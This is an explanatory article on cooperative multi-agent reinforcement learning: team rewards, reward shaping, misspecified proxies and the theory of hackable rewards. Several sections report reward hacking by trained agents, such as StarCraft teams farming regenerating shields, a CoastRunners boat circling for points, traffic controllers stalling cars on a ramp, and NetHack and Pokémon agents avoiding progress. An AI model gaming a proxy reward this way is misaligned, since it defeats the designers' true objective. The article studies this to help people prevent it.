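# Shared goals and proxy rewards in cooperative reinforcement learning

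## The parts of a cooperative scenario: goal, world and environment

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn to act as a team. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) name self-driving cars, drones, traffic routing and energy distribution as problems that suit the method, since each has many separate controllers and often a single operator who can state the overall aim.

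Designers can convey their aim to the agents only through substitutes. They write a reward to stand in for the aim, build a simplified setting where the agents can practise, and train them until the reward is high. If the reward or the setting is a poor substitute, the agents may become very good at something other than what the designers want.

The example from here on is a small warehouse where two robots carry parcels from the shelves to a loading door. The designers would judge a day's work by the number of undamaged parcels delivered by closing time. They train the robots in a simulator. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes a similar benchmark, the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), in which simulated robots on a grid find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and take them back. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 block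 of squares around it. It can move forward, turn, and load or unload a shelf, and it earns reward only for a completed delivery.

### Terms

A scenario is one cooperative task, made up of a shared goal, a world and the environment that represents that world. The shared goal is the outcome that the designers want the team to achieve, such as delivering parcels to the door undamaged before closing. The true objective is the measure by which the designers would judge the team if they could state and apply it perfectly, in this case the number of parcels delivered this way. The world is the real setting in which the team must reach the goal, including details that no model captures, such as a worn wheel or a bucket left in an aisle. The environment is the formal model or simulator in which the agents train.

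Published work uses these terms in different ways. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on a strategy game, a scenario is a map on which two armies meet. Samvelyan and colleagues list fourteen scenarios, including one with 27 Marines against 30, and vary the units, starting positions and terrain. Learning agents control one army, with one agent per unit, and the game's own scripts control the other, so the enemy is part of the environment. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) uses "scenario" for the degree to which one agent's goals overlap with its teammates'. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), which presents a platform for training robot teams and running them on hardware, uses the word in a sense closer to ours. Its scenarios are tasks such as fetching shelves, and the warehouse task appears both in simulation and on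 physical robots. The meaning of "environment" also varies. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an open environment as one whose important factors may change, which is close to what "world" means here.

### The formal model

The usual starting point is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Yuan and colleagues define it by six items:

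- N, the set of agents (the two robots).
- S, the set of states. A state s records everything that the environment keeps track of: where each robot stands, which way it faces, what it carries, which parcels are waiting.
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition rule: the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the team takes joint action a in state s.
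- Rᵢ(s, a), the reward of agent i. It depends on the joint action, so what one robot earns can turn on what the other does.
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

At each step all agents act simultaneously, P determines the next state, and each agent receives its reward. The game is fully cooperative when all the reward functions Rᵢ are the same function R, the team reward. Each agent receives the full team reward, so if a delivery is worth 1, each robot receives 1.

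Real robots rarely see the whole state. The partially observed version of the model therefore adds a set of possible observations Oᵢ for each agent and an observation function Z, which determines what each agent sees in a given state. With a common reward this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The common reward makes the problem cooperative, and the local views make it decentralised, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. The local views can hide a lot. A StarCraft unit in the benchmark of Samvelyan and colleagues cannot tell a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. (The label varies too. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, write the Dec-POMDP with a separate reward for each agent, where most authors require identical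 ones.)

Agent i's policy πᵢ assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed. In some papers, the policy depends only on the latest observation, and in others it depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The history helps a robot that passed a waiting parcel two steps ago and can no longer see it. Training produces the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ), which is the collection of all the agents' policies.

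The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, one complete run of the task, with later rewards discounted. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both measure a team by the expected value of this sum:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over everything left to chance: the starting state, the agents' own random choices and the transitions that P generates. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. A parcel delivered at step 10 then adds about 0.90 to the return, and one delivered at step 400 adds about 0.02. The designers count parcels at closing time, so they would value the two equally. They could instead drop the discount and set a fixed last step, which suits a warehouse that closes at six. This choice affects which joint policy is best.

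J(π) has no separate symbol for the shared goal or the world. The goal enters only through R, and the world only through P and Z. An algorithm that maximises J therefore solves the formal problem, regardless of what happens to the parcels.

Yuan and colleagues note that partially observed games are NEXP-hard, which means no method can solve every case quickly, so researchers rely on approximations. A common one is to train the agents centrally and run them separately. The learning algorithm may use the simulator's full state during training, but each finished policy has to act only on its own agent's observations.

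### Identical interests and symmetric ones

Two agents share a goal when they have identical preferences over outcomes, as when they belong to one team and win a prize together or not at all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from having symmetric objectives, where swapping the agents' names leaves the situation looking the same. If two agents want the same prize and only one can win it, their objectives are symmetric but they don't share a goal, even though the same words describe what each of them wants.

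When one parcel is left in the warehouse, either robot 1 or robot 2 could deliver it. If each robot earns 1 for its own deliveries, the two rank these outcomes in opposite order, and either could gain by blocking the other's path. Under a team reward, both earn 1 whichever robot delivers the parcel, so neither gains by blocking the other.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such cases on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', to pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always another's loss. Between them is a wide range of cases with mixed motives. People seldom reach the cooperative end. Hammond and colleagues give the example of sports teammates who all want to win the match but also care who scores the winning point. Software agents can reach it, because designers can give them all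 exactly the same objective. Hammond and colleagues think this is most likely when a single person or organisation deploys several agents on one job. They might use several because parts of the work must happen at the same time in different places, because a single controller would be too complex, or so that the others can carry on if one agent fails. The warehouse fits this description.

Agents with identical preferences can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on driving conventions, one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to them, and the two then chose their manoeuvres. Although they had the same aim, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without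 this fine-tuning. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the results provide little evidence of how often such failures would arise by accident, but they show that a common objective can leave open which of several good joint policies the team should follow.

### Writing a goal as a set of transitions

A goal such as "deliver the parcels" has to be put in a form that a program can check. Taylor-Davies and colleagues define a goal g as a set of transitions, Ω(g), paired with a value, r(g). A transition is a triple (s, a, s′) of a state, the action taken in it and the state that followed. In their foraging game, Ω(g) for the goal "collect apples" is the set of all transitions in which an apple is adjacent in s, the action is "collect", and the apple has been collected in s′. An agent receives r(g) for such a transition if it has this goal, and 0 otherwise.

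The delivery goal is likewise a set of transitions with a value of 1. The set contains every transition in which a robot at the door unloads an intact parcel and leaves it there intact before closing time. The state must therefore record both parcel damage and the time. If the simulator leaves out either one, no set of its transitions can pick out the undamaged, on-time deliveries, and the designers cannot express their goal in that environment however carefully they write the reward.

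The notation also gives an exact way to compare agents. Each agent i has a set Gᵢ of the goals that earn it a reward. Taylor-Davies and colleagues distinguish full overlap, where every goal in Gᵢ is also a goal of at least one teammate, from partial overlap and no overlap. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can either achieve it alone or find a teammate that shares it. With no overlap, it makes sense for the agent to pursue only the goals it can achieve alone.

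Overlapping goals are still weaker than a shared goal. Two robots may both have the goal "deliver parcels" while each is rewarded only for its own deliveries, which is the symmetric case again. To give them a common interest, the designers must reward every agent for each delivery, whichever robot makes it.

### The cooperative-landmarks experiment

Nisioti and colleagues tested whether it matters during training that agents work on the same goal. They used two simulated agents in a room with six coloured landmarks on its walls. At the start of each episode, each agent had one of 21 goals. Six were individual goals, each naming a single landmark, and fifteen were cooperative goals, each naming a pair. To meet a cooperative goal, the two agents had to cover both landmarks between them. Each agent received a reward of 1 when its own cooperative goal was met and 0.5 when its individual goal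 was met. Neither agent could see the other's goal or reward.

The researchers varied what they called alignment. At 0%, each agent drew its goal at random, independently of the other. At 50%, the researchers gave both agents the same goal in half of the episodes, and at 100% they did so in every episode. When agents share a goal, the same event rewards both, so 100% alignment amounts to training under a common reward. In the evaluation, every pair received a common goal, regardless of its training. The scores below come from the end of training, after about 426 million time steps, with 20 independent runs per method. Because individual goals give half the reward, even a flawless pair would average less than 1.

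| Alignment in training | Reward in evaluation | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.828 ± 0.044 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.913 ± 0.003 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.917 | 0.92 |

Pairs of agents without aligned goals scored lower and took longer to finish. Almost all of the drop in performance was on the cooperative goals, and the gap widened when the researchers removed the individual goals. Pairs that shared a goal in half of the episodes did nearly as well as pairs that always shared one, so the agents did not need a common goal in every episode.

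Two explanations were open. Unaligned agents might fail because the reward misled them: an agent that earned nothing could not tell whether it had acted badly or whether its partner had been pursuing something incompatible. Or they might simply have had too few episodes in which success was possible. To decide between these, Nisioti and colleagues let each agent see both goals. The agents did learn to recognise hopeless combinations, yet they performed no better than before, which points to the shortage of workable episodes. Simple counting supports this. For any pair of landmarks out of six, 6 of the 15 possible pairs have no landmark in common with it. In a room with only three landmarks, any two pairs share at least one, and there the unaligned agents caught up with the aligned ones. (One sentence of the paper has the differences growing in the smaller room, but its appendix and its own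 explanation of the result go the other way.)

The last column of the table shows how consistently an agent went to the same landmark when a cooperative goal involved two. Even with a common goal, the agents had to go to different landmarks, and neither could easily tell on the way which one the other was heading for. Aligned pairs mostly solved this by learning a fixed division of labour in training.

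In a variant of the same study without outside control, one agent drew a goal and sent a signal, and the other chose its own goal in response. Each learned only from its individual reward. These pairs scored 0.914, level with full alignment. But when the researchers cut the reward for individual goals to a quarter, the second agent sometimes learned to exploit the first. If its partner was heading for one landmark anyway, it picked a cooperative goal that included that landmark and collected the full reward. In the three-landmark room, such pairs received more reward in training than the theoretical maximum for agents that always hold the same goal, so higher total reward did not mean closer agreement on goals, in a simple room with two agents.

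### Where gaps can open

The team reward can differ from the shared goal. The warehouse designers may give a reward of 1 for every parcel that reaches the door and forget about damage, so a crushed parcel earns the same reward as an undamaged one. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. Samvelyan and colleagues state that the aim in their benchmark is to win battles, but the default training reward also includes points for damage dealt and enemies killed.

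The team reward and the individual rewards can also diverge when designers reward agents separately to make learning easier. RWARE has several such versions. In *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each robot receives 1 for its own deliveries only. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot that delivers receives 0.5 and its teammate 0.125. Under both schemes, a robot receives more if it makes the delivery itself than if its teammate does.

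Even a perfect reward does not close the remaining gap, between the environment and the world, because J(π) averages only over the transitions that P allows. If the simulated floor is always dry, the joint policy with the highest expected return may take every corner at full speed.

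## Writing the goal down as a reward

The warehouse designers can turn their goal into a reward fairly easily because they can count undamaged parcels, but this may not be possible for every goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

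### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference over histories of observations and actions. Because chance plays a part, the preference must also rank lotteries, which yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from classical utility theory:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designers prefer one or find them equally good.
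- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference that meets all four conditions has a utility function u, whose expected value ranks every lottery as the preference does. We can turn u into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history. But this reward can depend on everything since the start, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

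Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. If the designers put the same step t in front of two histories, the strength of their preference between the two must scale by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, and otherwise stay as it was. A preference meets all five conditions exactly when its utility has this form:

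u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for step t, and h is the rest of the history. The parcel count fits this form, with γ(t) always 1, as long as each step includes the time and whether the parcel is intact.

Other reasonable goals can't be written as a reward. Suppose the designers insist that no number of parcels justifies any added risk of injuring a worker. Let A be a day with 100 deliveries, B a day with 99, and C a day with an injury. Any gamble between A and C with some chance of C is worse than B, and A for certain is better than B, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as B and continuity fails. To write a reward, the designers must give an injury a finite penalty. If a delivery adds 1 and an injury subtracts 1,000, the best policy accepts an extra delivery whenever it adds less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury.

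Completeness also rules out some goals. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can encode a goal only if all the values in it are comparable and share a common measure. Designers who don't decide how many parcels a worker's privacy is worth before they write the reward will decide it by accident when they pick the numbers.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead. In their thought experiment, Alice must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only a reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

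Their smallest example has two states with two actions in each, which makes four policies. In a warehouse version, a robot crosses the floor once in the morning and once in the afternoon, each time by the left or the right aisle. The right aisle can bear one crossing a day but not two, so three plans are acceptable: left–left, left–right and right–left. Suppose some reward makes all three optimal, and the afternoon state contains no record of the morning's choice. Left–left and right–left earn the same, so the morning choice doesn't affect the total. Left–left and left–right also earn the same, so neither does the afternoon choice. Right–right must therefore earn as much as the other three, even though it breaks the floor.

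The designers could give a reward of 1 for each use of the left aisle and 0 for the right. The plans then total 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable plan scores above the bad one, but left–left scores strictly highest. Or they could record the morning's aisle in the state, which changes the environment but allows a reward that penalises a second crossing directly. Abel and colleagues also provide polynomial-time algorithms that take a task and an environment and either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

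If Alice wants exactly one policy, there is always a reward that expresses it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs one that gives +1 when the agent takes the desired action in a state and −1 otherwise. To write this reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what she hoped to learn from training. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks that designers are more likely to want, including those with several objectives and those where they care about risk as well as the average.

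Winning a battle and delivering a parcel are both goals well within these limits. But a reward can express such a goal exactly and still be nearly useless for learning.

### Why designers pay for intermediate steps

The simplest reward for the StarCraft benchmark, which Samvelyan and colleagues offer as an option, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Agents start by acting more or less at random. If they lose every early battle, every attempt earns the same reward, and the learning algorithm can't distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one. Even after a win, the algorithm must determine which moves mattered. On one map, for example, three ranged units must keep retreating from five close-combat units for at least 100 steps before the fight is over.

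A sparse reward, one that rarely arrives, becomes even sparser with several agents. Suppose two robots acting at random each have an independent 1-in-100 chance of completing their half of a joint task in an episode. If the team earns a reward only when both succeed, the chance of any reward is 1 in 10,000. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) adds that all the agents are learning at once, so an action that worked with a teammate's old policy may fail with its new one.

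Designers add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. The agents then train on a proxy reward, which may lead them away from the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone teaches agents nothing. Researchers commonly train on the game score instead, which also rises with killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

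This is reward hacking, in which an agent gains proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective. The NetHack agents earned their points within the scoring rules. The designers had assumed that the score would rise with progress, but in the early levels an agent could gain points without making progress.

### The StarCraft reward and the shields

The StarCraft benchmark's default reward gives points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend that everyone use this reward so that results are comparable, but they judge the teams by their win rate. Every 10,000 steps they pause training, run 32 test battles and measure the share in which the team destroys all its enemies within the time limit.

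In StarCraft, units of the Protoss race have shields that an attacker must wear down before it can hurt the unit itself. The shields grow back if nobody attacks for a while. The reward counted shield damage, and Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could finish off a Protoss unit, they repeatedly held back, let its shields recover and attacked the shields again.

A toy calculation shows why this can pay. The benchmark lets users set the reward values, so take 1 per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for a win. One enemy is left, its shields are down, and the next hit will kill it. Ignoring the damage from that last hit, the team earns 210 if it strikes now. If it waits, it can strip 40 points of shield in each cycle. Leaving discounting aside, five cycles bring 200 and six bring 240, so after six cycles the team has earned more than the kill and the win would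 have brought, even if it then runs out of time and loses. (Dividing all the rewards by one constant to keep the numbers small changes none of these comparisons.)

The team can earn even more by farming the shields for six cycles and then killing the unit, which gives 240 + 210 = 450. This counts as a win, so a team could drag out every battle and still have a 100% win rate. The designers would have to look at battle lengths or recordings to notice. Samvelyan describes the behaviour but gives no win rates, so it is unclear whether teams that farmed shields still won in practice.

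Discounting makes the result depend on how fast the shields return. Samvelyan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 in their experiments. If a cycle takes k steps and its 40 points arrive at the end, farming once before the kill is worth 0.99ᵏ × 250 at the moment of decision, against 210 for killing at once. The team therefore does better to farm first only if a cycle takes 17 steps or fewer, even though the reward function doesn't change with k.

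Dharna and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score includes points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire, but scoring on average 20 percent higher than human players. Points for items along a route can encourage progress, but not if the items come back. To find this flaw, designers have to check the reward function against the environment's rules, which can have faults of their own. After the researchers closed the shield loophole, for example, the StarCraft agents found a way to break the simulator.

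Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, tested how intermediate rewards affect the win rate. On a map with three Marines on the learning team, they defined the true reward as 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and used damage dealt as the intermediate reward. Teams that trained on damage alone won about half the time, because the reward gave them no reason to protect themselves. Training on the sum of the two rewards, weighted or unweighted, gave the same result. Teams that trained only on wins did not learn a good policy, because wins were too rare.

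In their own method, each agent trains separate policies on damage and on wins, plus a controller that chooses between them at each step. The controller learns only from wins. Experience gathered under one policy also trains the others, so the damage reward can lead the team into useful situations without counting towards the final objective. This method won close to 100% of battles with both learning algorithms tested. An earlier method that also trains separate policies did about as well. The test covered one small map, and its intermediate reward left out the kill bonuses in the benchmark's default reward, so the coin-flip result may not carry over to that default.

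### Shaping that cancels out

The shield exploit works because the team gains points when the shields go down and loses none when they recover. A reward that also subtracted points for the recovery would remove this gain. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule in 1999, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended it to several agents.

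The designers choose a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is. Whenever the environment moves from state s to state s′, they add this shaping reward to the original one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that runs from s₀ to a final state s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

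The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum is then γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The rule sets Φ to 0 in every final state, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts equally and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

In the warehouse, suppose that a delivery earns 1, the designers add a plain bonus of 1 for picking up a parcel, and γ is 0.9. A robot that lifts a parcel, puts it down on the next step, lifts it again on the step after that, and so on forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. A robot that delivers each parcel five steps after lifting it and lifts the next one five steps later earns only about 2.4, so the bonus makes repeated lifting worth more than twice as much as delivering parcels.

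We can replace the bonus with a potential that is 1 when the robot is carrying a parcel and 0 when it isn't. Lifting the parcel then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Putting it down earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts for −0.9 because it comes one step later. Together, the lift and drop earn 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the robot holds the parcel before putting it down, each step of holding earns −0.1 before discounting, and the total is still 0.

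Delivering a parcel also ends the carrying, so it too brings a penalty of 1, and over the whole trip only the original delivery reward is left. Shaping helps the robot because it receives 0.9 as soon as it lifts a parcel, several steps before the delivery.

If the designers forget the condition on final states and an episode ends with the robot still carrying a parcel, the sum keeps an extra γᵀ × 1. The robot therefore gains by holding a parcel at the end.

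The same method would close the shield loophole. Let Φ be minus the enemy's total health and shields. Ignoring discounting, the team earns 40 for dealing 40 points of damage and loses that reward if the enemy recovers those points. Over a whole battle, the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy, including those that lose, so they give the team no lasting reason to prefer damage over victory.

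The rule leaves the choice of Φ open. Lu and colleagues note that the ideal potential is the expected return from each state under the best policy. With that potential, an agent could choose well by considering only its next reward. But knowing it amounts to having already solved the problem, so in practice designers use a rough guess, such as how close a loaded robot is to the door.

### What changes with several agents

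With a single agent, the shaped problem and the original have the same best policies. If agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so theorists look at Nash equilibria, which are joint policies where no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy.

Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent i has its own potential Φᵢ. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts agent i's return from any state s by −Φᵢ(s) whichever policy it chooses, so a change of policy raises its return after shaping exactly when it would have done so before. They also show that for any shaping reward that doesn't come from a potential, one can construct a game in which it changes the equilibria. In their construction, one player can reach the same final state either directly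 or by a detour, and the shaping makes it prefer the wrong route. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular game.

A stronger conclusion holds when all agents share a team reward and receive the same shaping. The return of each joint policy from a given start then shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of joint policies does not change.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will learn. Suppose the two robots share an aisle. They deliver 10 parcels if both keep left and 6 if both keep right, because the right side is narrower. If they choose different sides, they jam and deliver none. Both conventions are equilibria, since a robot that switches alone brings the total to zero. If robot 2 keeps right more than 62.5% of the time, robot 1 also does better to keep right. Shaping can push the robots past this point. If the potential is high near shelves on the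 right, a robot early in training gets a bonus as soon as it moves toward them, before the learning algorithm has estimated the later penalty. The penalty eventually cancels the bonus, but by then each robot may have adapted to a partner that keeps right.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a central planner would avoid this problem because it could treat the team as a single agent and pick both robots' actions together.

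The guarantee also requires a fixed potential. Suppose the designers lower the carrying potential from 1 to 0.5 between a lift and the drop that follows. The robot received 0.9 for the lift but now loses only 0.45 for the drop after discounting, a net gain of 0.45. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys twelve families of methods that adjust rewards during training, including some that rely on large language models, and examines which guarantees still hold.

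ARMS learns intermediate rewards by comparing pairs of trajectories by their sparse reward and fitting a denser reward that ranks them in the same order. Abboud and Gal prove that if the two rewards rank all trajectories identically and the environment contains no randomness, the Nash equilibria stay the same. A reward learned from limited data may not rank every trajectory correctly. When they trained agents to find paths through a grid, ARMS improved learning from sparse rewards, but agents that explored too little sometimes fell into repetitive movements that the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

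Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If a crushed parcel earns the same reward as an intact one, a joint policy that throws parcels at the door ranks as high after shaping as it did before.

### Three ways to get the reward wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds. It explains them using the example of a city where the goal is short commutes and little acceleration, since accelerating burns fuel.

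A proxy with the wrong weights includes everything that matters but in the wrong proportions. The city might penalise acceleration too lightly and get more emissions than it wanted. The warehouse designers would make this mistake if they deducted 0.01 for a crushed parcel when each one costs them as much as ten deliveries bring in.

If designers choose the wrong concept, the proxy measures something other than the goal, even if both have the same name. A city can define congestion as long commutes or as low average speed, and the two usually occur together. The warehouse designers might reward the distance that loaded robots travel because they expect busy robots to deliver more, but the robots could then learn to take unnecessarily long routes.

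A proxy has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a controller can improve the measured speeds by pushing traffic onto local streets. In the warehouse, the designers might count collisions only in the main aisle, where they have a camera.

### The 2022 experiments

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them with a "true reward" they had also written. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and recorded whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly along with a change in behaviour.

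| Environment | Proxy reward | Error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health cost too small | Weights | No | No |
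| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly in four of them. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases and wrong concepts in three of four, but these are too few cases to show that one kind of mistake is generally worse. The "No" entries also depend on what the researchers varied. The table lists the Riverraid proxy for smooth movement as harmless, yet when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

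In the traffic example where the proxy uses the wrong concept, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the automated ones. Its inputs are the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars just ahead and behind. The proxy rewards the average speed of all cars, while the true objective is a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the automated cars on the ramp indefinitely. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to make room for them, but the passengers in the stopped cars could not finish their commutes.

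A made-up example shows how average speed, the proxy, can diverge from commute time. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 22 travel at 22 metres per second. If they stay stopped on the ramp, the highway cars travel at 25, and the average over all 22 cars rises to 500 ÷ 22, or about 22.7. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, but its commute keeps getting longer until it moves.

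Pan and colleagues describe a single learned policy that controls all the automated cars. In a second road network, a bottleneck, it controlled between one and four cars among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers. The experiment therefore shows what a faulty reward does to a single controller, but it doesn't test whether several cooperating learners, each with its own view and policy, would find the same trick or find it as easily.

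Some of the other results depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the insulin environment, the proxy rewarded low health risk, while the true reward favored low cost to the patient. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall. A patient with good insurance might consider this a success. Likewise, the larger policy networks for COVID-19 imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They count as failures because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat.

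A proxy can fail even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy. In most of the cases with reward hacking, it was clearly positive, both early in training and when the policy earned its highest proxy reward. The only case with a negative correlation was the merge task in which speed replaced commute time in the proxy. So if a proxy tracks the true objective when tested on a barely trained team, designers still can't conclude that it is safe to train on.

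The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They compared each unknown policy's choices with those of a small network they trusted in the same situations, because a large difference might signal reward hacking. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector for the COVID-19 policies scored 88% on that task but only 57% on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

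Four years later, Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They report that similar failures persist in systems built on large models trained on internet data, and that the abilities of these models can make the failures worse. They selected cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often a faulty reward leads to trouble. Some of the faults were easy to fix once someone had watched the agents. For example, a programmer training an agent to play Pokémon rewarded it for reaching screens it had not seen before, but the agent stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture. After he raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

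## What happens when a proxy reward is optimised

Only some of the proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did harm as networks grew. Designers would like to know before training whether their own proxy will. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe whatever route the learning algorithm takes. They assume that the true objective is itself a reward function, even if the designers can't write it down. Every policy then has both an expected proxy return and an expected true return.

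### Unhackable proxies

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If no two policies fit this description, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return.

Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, any plan with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. The proxy is therefore unhackable, because raising its return never lowers the value to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning just the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner, to cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen,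 which is worth 2.

The two-room proxy is safe because the robot has only eight plans, one for each set of rooms. Suppose the robot can also choose between plans at random. If it switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and cleaning nothing the other half, the proxy return rises from 0 to 0.5 while the true return falls from 1 to 0.5, so the proxy is now hackable.

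### Why random policies change the answer

A policy's expected return depends on how often it does each thing:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

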